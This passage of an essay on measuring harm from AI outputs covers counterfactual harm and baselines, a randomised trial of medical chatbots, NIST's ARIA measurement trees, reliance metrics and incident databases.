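Even when people agree on how severe each harm is, the total may be hard to accept. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. If a moderate headache has a severity of 1 and a premature death has a severity of one million, then five million headaches are five times as bad as one death. Norcross claims that most people would consider the death worse than any number of headaches.

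Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group, which can be a single person. This could make a death count for more than its severity alone would. But a fixed penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death, to just over 11 million if the penalty is ten million. Somebody also has to choose the penalty, the groups it protects and how unequal the harm must be to trigger it.

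They also consider replacing probabilities with weights that reflect how people treat risk. In their example, a driverless car that stays 20% below the speed limit cuts the risk of a fatal accident from one in a million per trip to one in two million. People still prefer the faster car, perhaps because they treat both risks as zero. Such weights may describe people's choices well, but they would be a poor rule for evaluating a chatbot, because a one-in-a-million disaster would happen about 1,000 times in a billion answers.

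### Harm compared with what would have happened

Severity measures how bad an outcome is, but not whether the output made it worse. If Irene would otherwise have phoned the benefits office and learned the right date, the chatbot cost her $800. If she would have misread the letter in the same way on her own, she would have lost the money anyway, and the chatbot left her no worse off.

Counterfactual harm is the amount by which a person is worse off than they would have been under a stated alternative, or baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define it formally. Let *y* be what happened after action *a*, let *y*\* be something that could have happened under the baseline, and let *U* be how good an outcome is for the person. Then

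harm = Σ P(*y*\* given *a* and *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

The probability is the chance that *y*\* would have happened to this person, given what did happen. The "max" leaves out cases where the person would have been worse off under the baseline. Those cases count as benefit instead, and the two are connected:

average outcome with the action − average outcome with the baseline = expected benefit − expected harm

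Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of surviving untreated, the results for 100 patients are:

| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
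| Would live | Lives | 50 | 40 |
| Would live | Dies | 0 | 10 |
| Would die | Lives | 30 | 40 |
| Would die | Dies | 20 | 10 |

Either way 80 patients survive, which is 30 more than without treatment. But treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived, and treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason. To build the preference into a decision, they subtract a multiple of the harm:

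score = average outcome − *λ* × expected harm

Here *λ* measures how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. If survival is worth 1 and *λ* is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

They also applied the method to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that was best on average, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. Harm here means having worse symptoms than without the drug, so the figures don't include side effects.

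One objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the treatment. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 80 of 100 patients survive with it and 50 of 100 without it, but not which of the 20 who died would otherwise have lived. The treatment could have harmed anywhere from zero to 20 of them. The figure of ten comes from the assumption about the allergy.

Richens and colleagues accept that harm cannot be calculated from outcome data alone and that a causal model is needed. They also prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that for any objective that ignores counterfactuals and depends only on actions and outcomes, some change in the environment would make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful. Another action would then do at least as well on average with less harm. They do not prove that such a change is likely.

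### The dispute over the baseline

Richens and colleagues compare an action with a baseline action. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead use a default level of well-being. On their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below the default and causes a worse outcome than an alternative would have. In *Quantifying Harm*, they measure the amount as

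harm = the lower of the default and the alternative outcome − the actual outcome

The measure counts a negative result as zero and uses the alternative that gives the largest harm. If a customary tip is $20, but Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, the default is $20 and the most she could have left is $5, so she harms the waiter by $4. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the default is zero and she does no harm.

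The two approaches disagree about the treatments. Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured and compare each option with all the others. Treatment 1 then harms 16 patients in 100, because 20 die and 80% of those would have lived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all 20 of the patients who die. Applying the same reasoning to giving no treatment completes the table:

| Patients harmed per 100 | Compared with no treatment | Compared with every option |
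|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 20 |
| No treatment | 0 | 46 |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline should fit the question. If guidelines require treatment 1, a doctor who withholds it should be compared with one who gives it, and by that comparison withholding it harms 30 patients in 100. Richens and colleagues also object that Beckers and colleagues call treatment 1 harmful even though no patient does worse with it than without it.

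These numbers are mostly useful for different decisions. A patient deciding whether to take the only available drug needs the comparison with no treatment, while a hospital choosing between drugs needs to know which patients the other drug would have saved. The statement "Treatment 1 harms 16 patients in 100" is misleading unless it includes what the treatment was compared with.

A harder problem arises when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a dangerously wrong dose that they would otherwise have found on a website. Compared with a web search, the chatbot did no harm, and its developer could make this argument about any output that repeats a common error.

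Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. They conclude that the heart attack harmed him because it caused his death, even though the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Richens and colleagues can reach a similar verdict by counting only the direct effect of an action and excluding the other threat. The direct effect seems more relevant to whether the developer is at fault, while the total effect seems more relevant to whether removing the chatbot would make anyone safer.

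### What the chatbot replaces

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom and follow its advice, and 100 of them end up in hospital. This table uses made-up numbers to compare the chatbot with three things they might have done instead:

| Alternative | In hospital with the alternative | In hospital only with the chatbot (harmed) | In hospital only with the alternative (helped) |
|---|---|---|---|
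| Nothing | 300 | 10 | 210 |
| A web search | 150 | 30 | 80 |
| Seeing a doctor | 40 | 80 | 20 |

The same answers harm 10, 30 or 80 people, depending on the baseline. The chatbot is much better than nothing and clearly worse than a doctor, but its accuracy and confidence scores would be the same whichever baseline is used.

People differ in what they would have done without the chatbot. If 30% would have done nothing, 50% would have searched the web and 20% would have seen a doctor, and the rates above hold within each group, the chatbot harms 34 people and helps 107. An evaluator could estimate those shares by asking users what they would have done, though people may not predict this well.

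Using no advice as the baseline would also remove most omissions from the count of harms. If a chatbot doesn't recommend a needed blood test, the patient is no worse off than with no advice. Omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found, and these would be counted as failures to help instead. That would be wrong if the incomplete answer reassured someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor.

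Wu and colleagues compare their models with doing nothing, which had potential for severe harm in more cases than any model did. But the difference between a model's rate and the rate for doing nothing is benefit minus harm, so it could hide patients whom the model's advice would harm but doing nothing would not.

The baseline can also be something else the system could have done. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car that swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer compares the swerve with staying on course, which would have injured Bob more severely, while Bob compares it with a warning, which he says would have let him steer around the car unhurt. The city could likewise compare the chatbot's answer with no answer, and Irene could compare it with "Return the form by 31 March", which would have saved her $800.

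What people would otherwise have done is usually a sensible baseline, but it can understate the harm an organisation causes. Suppose the city closes its phone line when it launches the chatbot. Claimants like Irene then have nobody else to ask, so the chatbot looks less harmful than it would if the line had stayed open. Comparing the chatbot with the phone line is fairer, because otherwise the city could reduce the chatbot's measured harm by taking away the alternatives.

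## Measuring what happens to people who use the output

A randomised trial can measure a baseline instead of assuming one. Researchers give some people a chatbot, leave others to do what they normally would, and compare the groups' outcomes.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants played the patient, chose what to do on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

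The three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their list. For the headache, the list included subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, so that every group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models:

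| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts the control group's rate at about 48% or a little less. This group was also better at naming the most serious conditions.

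The groups did not differ detectably in what they chose to do. Overall, about 43% of choices were correct, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. With 600 answers per group, a difference of a few percentage points could have gone undetected.

A patient's health usually depends more on what they do than on whether they can name the illness. The trial is therefore better evidence that the chatbots failed to help than that they did harm. It also weighted all wrong choices equally, so staying at home with a brain haemorrhage counted the same as calling an ambulance for something minor.

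### Where the right answers went missing

Some correct answers were lost before the models gave any advice. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%.

One reason is that people left out information the model needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users gave only part of it at first. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later.

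The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but under 34.5% of users' final answers included one. Users must also have left out the right suggestion, then, in at least about half of the conversations that contained one.

Participants had trouble picking out a relevant condition because most of the models' suggestions were wrong. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

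The scoring may exaggerate the gap between people and models. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants gave short ones. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, because its members answered the same question in the same way.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed such errors and steered the conversation away from them, but one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

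Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so it would be unfair to blame the missing symptoms on carelessness. Doctors ask questions for this reason, and Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot needs to be able to do the same.

### Exams and simulated patients

A trial with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would give the same results.

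The researchers took 236 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA that covered the conditions in the scenarios. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with its users' results on both tasks. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons. In several cases the model scored above 80% and its users below 20%. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they would have been little help in predicting where users would struggle.

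The defect rates of Magooda and colleagues and the scores in ImpactBench both depend on simulated users. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients did much better than the real participants, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

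Simulated users whose average accuracy differs from real users' could still be useful if they did poorly in the same scenarios. To test this, the researchers fitted a line that predicts real users' accuracy in each scenario from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users score 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, real users also score 10 points higher on average.

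| Model | Slope for choosing an action | Slope for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

All six slopes are well below 1, but each comes from only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a moderate relationship in some cases. The trial clearly shows that simulated users can make a system look better than it is, but it is weaker evidence that simulated users reveal nothing about which scenarios go wrong.

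### Trials with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. The models in the trial already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so better medical knowledge alone might not help users much. A model might help them more by asking better questions and explaining its answer more clearly.

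A more recent trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested something similar with US adults who used a chatbot in the Google Health app before seeing a doctor. Everyone used Gemini 2.5 Flash. For some people, the model had only minimal instructions, while for others it had instructions to ask about their health, explain what would probably happen at the visit, suggest questions for the doctor and write a summary.

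| Share of positive ratings | Minimal instructions | Structured instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients: confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Clinicians: preparation was comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: advice fitted the patient's health | 90.4% | 98.9% |

The model had the same medical knowledge in both groups, so the improvement came from how it conducted the conversation. This supports the view that much of the problem comes from how the model and user communicate.

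The trial has no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that preparing with AI is better than preparing without it. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that counted, and patients returned a survey for 460 of the 866 conversations. Most of the outcomes are patients' feelings and opinions before the visit. Two weeks later, when patients could have said whether the preparation was useful, they returned surveys for only 95 conversations. Google's researchers were testing the company's own product, so Google had an interest in the result.

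Clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated. The researchers tested for a correlation stronger than 0.3, so there may be a weaker one. Still, when patients feel well prepared, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a clinician would rate their preparation as good.

In another Google study, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but 98 patients are too few to rule out a serious problem. Even if 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 98. The study also covered only one hospital and had no comparison group.

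People with medical training may benefit much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomised 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students probably knew which findings to give the model and which suggestions to take seriously. So the losses that Bean and colleagues found aren't inevitable, and a trial with one kind of user may not predict results for another.

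### NIST's pilot with fixed prompts, attackers and ordinary users

Doctors can agree on a best action in medicine, but NIST wanted a method that would also work for applications with no agreed answer. Its *ARIA Design Document* (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) calls for methods that account for "what happens when people use AI in real world contexts". In its plan for the ARIA pilot, NIST (2024) argued that people use language models for so many purposes that tests against a reference answer are "unable to assess harms and impacts".

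Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST chose safe tasks that stand in for more dangerous ones:

| Task | Rule for the application | What the task stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Protecting private or dangerous information |
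| Meal Planner | Respect the user's diet and preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Give factual travel information | Confident false statements |

An application breaks its rule if it gives out prohibited information or withholds permitted information, so it can't get a good score by refusing everything.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed list of prompts. For the meal planner, the engineer asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy, a guest with coeliac disease or a $50 budget. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rule, for example by getting it to suggest a recipe with a forbidden ingredient. In field testing, people used the application to plan a meal they might want to eat.

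Seven experts then answered questions about 508 conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. Even with such simple rules, the experts couldn't always tell whether an application had broken one. Of their 741 answers to that question, 111 were "unable to determine".

### How the meal planner scored 6.30

NIST combined all these answers in a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines a measurement tree as a metric with individual data points at the bottom, where every number above them summarises the numbers directly below it. The designers choose how to summarise at each point, for example with an average or a maximum. NIST's tree, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk.

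The calculation runs as follows:

1. Summarise the individual answers to each question.
2. Combine the question scores into one score from the experts and one from the users.
3. Average those two scores for each kind of test.
4. Take the highest of the three test scores.

In model testing, the meal planner's experts answered five questions, with scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. Their average is

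(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

Model testing involved no users, so 6.30 is also the score for the whole test. The other two tests had both:

| Kind of test | Experts | Users | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | None | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

The meal planner's overall score is 6.30, the highest of its three test scores. Averaging them would have given 4.16, and taking the median would have given 3.39.

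The summarising functions also vary lower down the tree. Greenberg and colleagues list both the mean and the median for field testing. The published numbers fit the mean for the experts and the median for the field users. The users' five question scores were 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59, which have a median of 2.03 and a mean of 2.46.

Taking the maximum is a cautious choice, because a good result on one test can't offset a bad one on another. But it means the meal planner's overall score comes entirely from the test with no users. The planner would still score 6.30 even if its developers made it perfectly safe for the field testers. Greenberg and colleagues add that the high scores in model testing come from small samples.

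Anyone can check all this in the tree. A single published score of 6.30 would not have shown that people who used the application rated its risk at 2.03.

### Did the users miss the risks?

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap between the experts' 6.30 in model testing and the users' 2.03 in field testing. The users may have missed problems that experts would spot, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may be unlike real requests.

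The experts' own scores help to decide between these. They answered the same five questions in all three tests:

| What the question concerned | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic functioning | 9.00 | 3.15 | 1.88 |
| Quality of the response | 7.00 | 3.05 | 2.92 |
| Breaking the rule | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Out-of-date information | 4.24 | 3.35 | 5.12 |
| Another aspect of usefulness | 5.95 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
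| Average | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Experts who read the field testers' conversations gave them an average score of 2.84, less than half their score for the fixed prompts. Most of the gap therefore remains when experts do all the judging, so inattentive users can't be the main explanation. The prompts, or the way the application handled them, are more likely causes. The samples were small, so chance could also have played a large part.

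Within field testing, the experts' 3.56 is still well above the users' 2.03, but the two groups answered different questions, so the gap may not mean that users underestimate risk. The experts' highest score, 7.42, was for superfluous information, which the users' questions did not cover. On the most similar questions, about whether the meal planner went against the user's diet, the users' score was higher, at 3.33 compared with the experts' 2.50.

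Even that comparison may mislead, because answers put on the same scale can still mean different things. Users chose one of four answers to show how strongly they agreed that the application had given them information that conflicted with their diet. If NIST spread those answers evenly from 0 to 10, "disagree" scores 3.33 and only "strongly disagree" scores 0. A user who saw no conflict but chose "disagree" would then add to the application's risk score.

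NIST warns against comparing the scores of different applications, because each application did a different task. Greenberg and colleagues also say the trees should not be used to rank models, because the trees don't yet show how uncertain the scores are.

These scores measure validity and reliability, not harm. A recipe with nuts causes harm only if someone with a nut allergy eats the dish. The field testers' questionnaire came closer to measuring harm because it included a question about how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal, but the CoRIx score leaves out their answers.

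NIST has continued the work. Its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published in September 2026, outlines the components of an evaluation in this style.

### How far people follow the advice

Asking whether someone would cook the meal is one way to measure reliance, the extent to which a person's decision follows a system's output. Reliance matters because most bad advice does harm only if someone relies on it.

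When the answer is a number, researchers can use a measure called the weight of advice. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a claimant expects $100 a week in benefits, the chatbot's answer is $200, and the claimant then revises the estimate to $160. The claimant has moved $60 of the $100 between the two figures, so the weight of advice is 0.6. It would be 0 if the claimant had ignored the chatbot and 1 if they had adopted its figure. If the claimant's first estimate had already been $200, the measure would be undefined, because we couldn't tell whether the advice had any effect.

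The weight of advice doesn't show whether following the advice was a good idea. If the claimant will really get $200, the chatbot has reduced their error from $100 to $40. If they will really get $120, it has increased their error from $20 to $40. The weight of advice is 0.6 in both cases.

The same problem arises with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two groups each make 100 decisions, and the advice is right for 80 of them:

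| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 70 of 80 | 62 of 80 |
| Follows wrong advice | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Follows advice overall | 80% | 80% |
| Makes the right decision | 80% | 64% |

Both groups follow 80% of the advice overall, but group B does much worse. It follows 90% of the wrong advice, while group A follows 50%. Evaluators therefore need to report over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people follow, separately from under-reliance, the share of right advice that they reject.

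An experiment can measure over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions with a model's help, for 16 rounds each. The researchers did not tell them that the model's answer or citations were wrong on some questions. The physicians were more accurate with the model's help, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues often made the opposite mistake of dropping correct suggestions.

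Surveys can measure reliance more cheaply, though they depend on what people remember and admit. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 said they had followed the advice, and 12 said they had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Yun and Bickmore interpret the lower rate of following advice as caution, but the lower rate of checking fits that interpretation less well. The survey didn't establish how much of the advice was right.

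Over-reliance supplies a number that accuracy and severity leave out. For advice that does harm only when it is wrong and someone follows it,

expected loss = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice followed × loss when followed

If 4% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, claimants follow half of those, and each one they follow costs $800, the expected loss is $16 per answer. If claimants check the answers less, the loss can rise even as errors fall, as with the upgraded chatbot described earlier.

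This formula still doesn't account for Irene's case. She followed a correct answer as she understood it, so she would probably count as a success in a study of reliance.

### Incident records and their missing denominators

Trials end after a few minutes or weeks, and they cover only the situations that researchers thought of. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare most current testing to a clinical trial and argue that AI also needs to be monitored in use, much as medicines are after they go on sale. They describe two harms that a count of false or offensive outputs would miss. One is a public-service chatbot that gives accurate information in a format that people with disabilities can't use. The other comes from a workplace study in which generative AI left employees with more tasks and more fragmented work.

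Schwartz and Waters are setting up a forum at Virginia State University, called FRAME, to watch large panels of people use commercial systems for realistic tasks. Their paper describes the plan but gives no results, so it can't yet show that such panels predict harm better than existing tests.

Incident databases simply collect reports of harm that people connect with AI systems, often from news stories and lawsuits. A well-documented case can prove that a type of harm happens and show how, as the wrongful arrests did for facial recognition, but it can't show how often the harm happens.

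To get from reports to a rate, an evaluator needs to know how much people use the system and how likely a harm is to be reported:

harm rate = reports / (conversations × chance that a harm is reported)

Suppose a database holds 40 reports about a popular chatbot and 10 about one that hospitals use. Hospital staff must report problems, while most members of the public never do.

| | Popular chatbot | Hospital chatbot |
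|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Conversations | 100 million | 5 million |
| Reports per million conversations | 0.4 | 2 |
| Chance that a harm is reported | 2% | 20% |
| Harms per million conversations | 20 | 10 |

The popular chatbot looks worse by number of reports, better by reports per conversation, and worse again once the evaluator allows for unreported harm. A public database usually contains only the number of reports.

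Many incident records also grade severity, for example from inconvenience to death. The grade depends on which details the source includes. A news story about an arrest may appear before anyone knows whether the person will lose their job, so a coder who never returns to the case may grade it too low. Coders also need a rule for near misses, where a dangerous output harmed nobody because someone noticed it in time.

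Severe harms are more likely than minor ones to reach the news, so they are overrepresented in incident databases. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 minor harms and 20 severe ones. If people report 1% of the minor harms and half of the severe ones, the database will contain ten of each. Half of its records will describe severe harms, although only about 2% of the harms were severe.

### Rates in real conversations

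A company that runs a chatbot can use an automated classifier to estimate what share of real conversations show signs of harm. Incident databases can't provide this rate because they don't record the total number of conversations. OpenAI published rates of this kind on users' mental health in October 2025, and Anthropic published a study in 2026 of conversations that could disempower users.

These rates are easier to interpret than a defect rate from a test set because they reflect what people ask. But they depend heavily on whether they count conversations or users. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations in a month, and the classifier flags 20 of the 20,000 conversations, or 0.1%. If each flagged conversation belongs to a different person, 2% of users have been flagged. If they all belong to one person, only 0.1% of users have been flagged, but that person may be in serious trouble.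 A company can make the same data look more or less alarming by choosing which rate to publish.

False flags can inflate these rates more than they inflate defect rates, because worrying conversations are rarer in ordinary use than in a test set designed to provoke harm.

Conversation logs also stop when the user closes the app. They may show that someone asked about a dose and got a wrong answer, but usually not whether the person took that dose. The log of Irene's conversation would show a correct answer and perhaps a thank-you, but the missed deadline would appear only in the city's payment records.

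### What such records can show about cause

People who already feel desperate may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night and costs nothing, so a high rate of distressed conversations does not mean that the chatbot causes distress. The rate could be the same whether the chatbot is making them worse, making them better or having no effect.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the share of worrying conversations doubles after an update, the new version may be harmful, but the company may also have attracted different users, changed its classifier or made people more comfortable confiding in the chatbot.

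Individual cases can provide stronger evidence when the records are complete. If a transcript shows the advice, and other documents show what the person did and why, an investigator may be able to establish that the advice led to the action. The investigator still has to judge what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Random assignment gives the best evidence about average effects, and an organisation can sometimes use it without running a special trial. Suppose the city suspects that claimants misread "within 30 days of the date on your letter". Its chatbot could give that answer to 5,000 claimants, chosen at random, and give another 5,000 the calendar date. The city then looks at its own records:

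| Answer | Claimants | Late forms |
|---|---|---|
| "Within 30 days of the date on your letter" | 5,000 | 150 (3%) |
| "By 31 March" | 5,000 | 50 (1%) |

A difference of 100 late forms is far too large to be due to chance. If each late form costs a claimant $800, the vaguer wording costs claimants $80,000 in total, or $16 per reader. The city should switch to the calendar date as soon as the difference is clear.

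The experiment works because late forms are fairly common and the city already records them. A test with 10,000 claimants would almost certainly miss a harm that happens to one user in a million, and the only sign of it might be a report in an incident database.

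## How harm reports compare with confidence reports

The city's experiment with two versions of its answer would take weeks, because nobody knows which claimants are late until the forms arrive. The chatbot's confidence score of 0.94 is available as soon as it has written the answer. This table compares the results of harm measures with confidence scores and with the similarity scores of facial recognition:

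| | Similarity score | Confidence score | Harm report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number is about | How alike two faces are | How likely an answer is to be correct | How bad the consequences are or could be |
| Whether a correct answer exists | Yes, the photographs show the same person or they don't | Yes for a deadline, often not for advice | Not needed, but people must agree on what counts as harm |
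| What it describes | One pair of images | One word, claim or answer | Usually a whole system in a particular use |
| Who must interpret it | An officer or border guard | The reader, or whoever sets a review rule | A developer, buyer or regulator |
| What it costs | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, or a few extra replies | Anything from automated grading to a trial with over 1,000 people |
| When it is available | At once | At once | Before release for test results, weeks or years later for outcomes |
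| How it can mislead | It looks like a probability | A high score looks like a promise that the answer is safe to follow | A count of bad outputs looks like a count of injured people |

There are exceptions. Physicians graded single answers for potential harm in the medical benchmark described earlier, but they first had to rate thousands of possible actions. And calibration describes a whole system, although each confidence score describes one output.

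A system can use a confidence score to withhold a doubtful answer before anyone acts on it. Harm reports usually come too late for that, but they can show that people are misreading a correct answer.

Acting on either kind of report requires a threshold, which has to be set separately. As shown earlier, 94% confidence is enough to give a closing time but not a deadline, because a wrong deadline harms the claimant much more. Even choosing a confidence threshold therefore requires a judgement about harm.

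Like confidence reports, harm reports require someone to judge what level is acceptable. If 3% of the claimants who use a city's chatbot send their form late, the city has to decide whether that is too many. It can't insist on zero, because some people will be late whatever the chatbot writes.

### Printing a harm score beside each answer

Facial recognition systems often print a similarity score beside a face, so a chatbot could print a harm score beside an answer. One candidate is the reader's expected loss, which weights the loss from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one by how likely each is. With a 94% chance that the answer is right, the three readers would need different scores:

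| Reader | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, who reads the date correctly | $0 | $800 | $48 |
| Tom, who has already sent his form | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Irene, who misreads the date | $800 | $800 | $800 |

The chatbot can't choose among these scores because all three people typed the same question. If it assumed that everyone follows the answer and that one reader in fifty misreads it, it would print $63 for all of them, which is too high for Rosa and Tom and far too low for Irene. A similarity score doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the two images, not on who looks at them.

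The chatbot could ask more questions, such as whether the claimant has already sent the form. But Irene doesn't know that she has misread the letter, so she couldn't report it. For medical or financial advice, the chatbot might need to collect a lot of private information just to compute the score.

A harm score can also change the harm it predicts. If Irene saw "$800" and phoned the office, she would lose nothing, and the score would look wrong because it had prevented the loss. If a low score made people careless, they could lose more than it predicted. Confidence scores are much easier to check because the reader's reaction doesn't change whether an answer is correct.

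A harm score is little use when the reader intends the harm. If a violent man asks for his former partner's address, printing "severe harm" beside it does not protect her, so the chatbot should withhold the address.

One good reply from supporters of harm scores is to give a score for a stated use instead of for each reader. For example, a city could report that 3% of claimants who asked about deadlines sent their forms late, compared with 1% of those who got a calendar date. These figures make clear whom they describe, but they may not apply when people use the same model for something else.

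The second reply is to replace the number with a warning that depends on severity. The chatbot could write next to a deadline, "If you miss this date, your payments may stop. Check it with the office." This requires knowing that a missed deadline is serious, but not how likely this claimant is to miss it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a similar warning for facial recognition tools, which would assess a photograph's quality and tell users when a reliable match is unlikely. Such warnings have to be rare, since people will probably ignore one that appears on every answer.

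The third is to publish a profile, with separate results for each group of users, each level of severity and each alternative to the system. NIST's measurement trees work a little like this, since anyone can look beneath the top score. A profile suits the city's officials, who have time to study it before they buy a chatbot, but it would not help Irene, who wants to know when to post a form.

Warning readers and giving buyers a harm profile would be more useful than printing a harm score beside every output. A single score is most justified where everyone uses the output in the same way and would lose about the same amount if it went wrong.

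### Weighing facial recognition against the harm it could prevent

Police can't use similarity scores to decide whether to scan a crowd. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, proposed a framework for that decision. It compares security harm, the harm that might follow if police fail to find the person they are looking for, with privacy loss, which depends on how many people the cameras scan and what kind of place they scan.

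Police should use the system only if the privacy loss is below a limit:

limit = *w* × *h*ʳ − *t*

Here *h* is the security harm, *w* is the probability that the wanted person will appear, and *r* is the system's reliability, from 0 to 1. The last term, *t*, rises from 0 for a deployment of less than a week to 0.5 for one of more than a month. If the harm is 10, the system is fully reliable and the deployment lasts less than a week, a 50% chance that the person will appear justifies a privacy loss of up to 5, and a 30% chance justifies a loss of up to 3.

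Negri and colleagues use broad levels of harm and privacy loss instead of exact numbers. Each pair of levels forms a rectangle on a graph, and they recommend deployment if more than half of the rectangle lies below the limit. They let the shape of the rectangles vary between countries, because some societies accept surveillance more readily than others.

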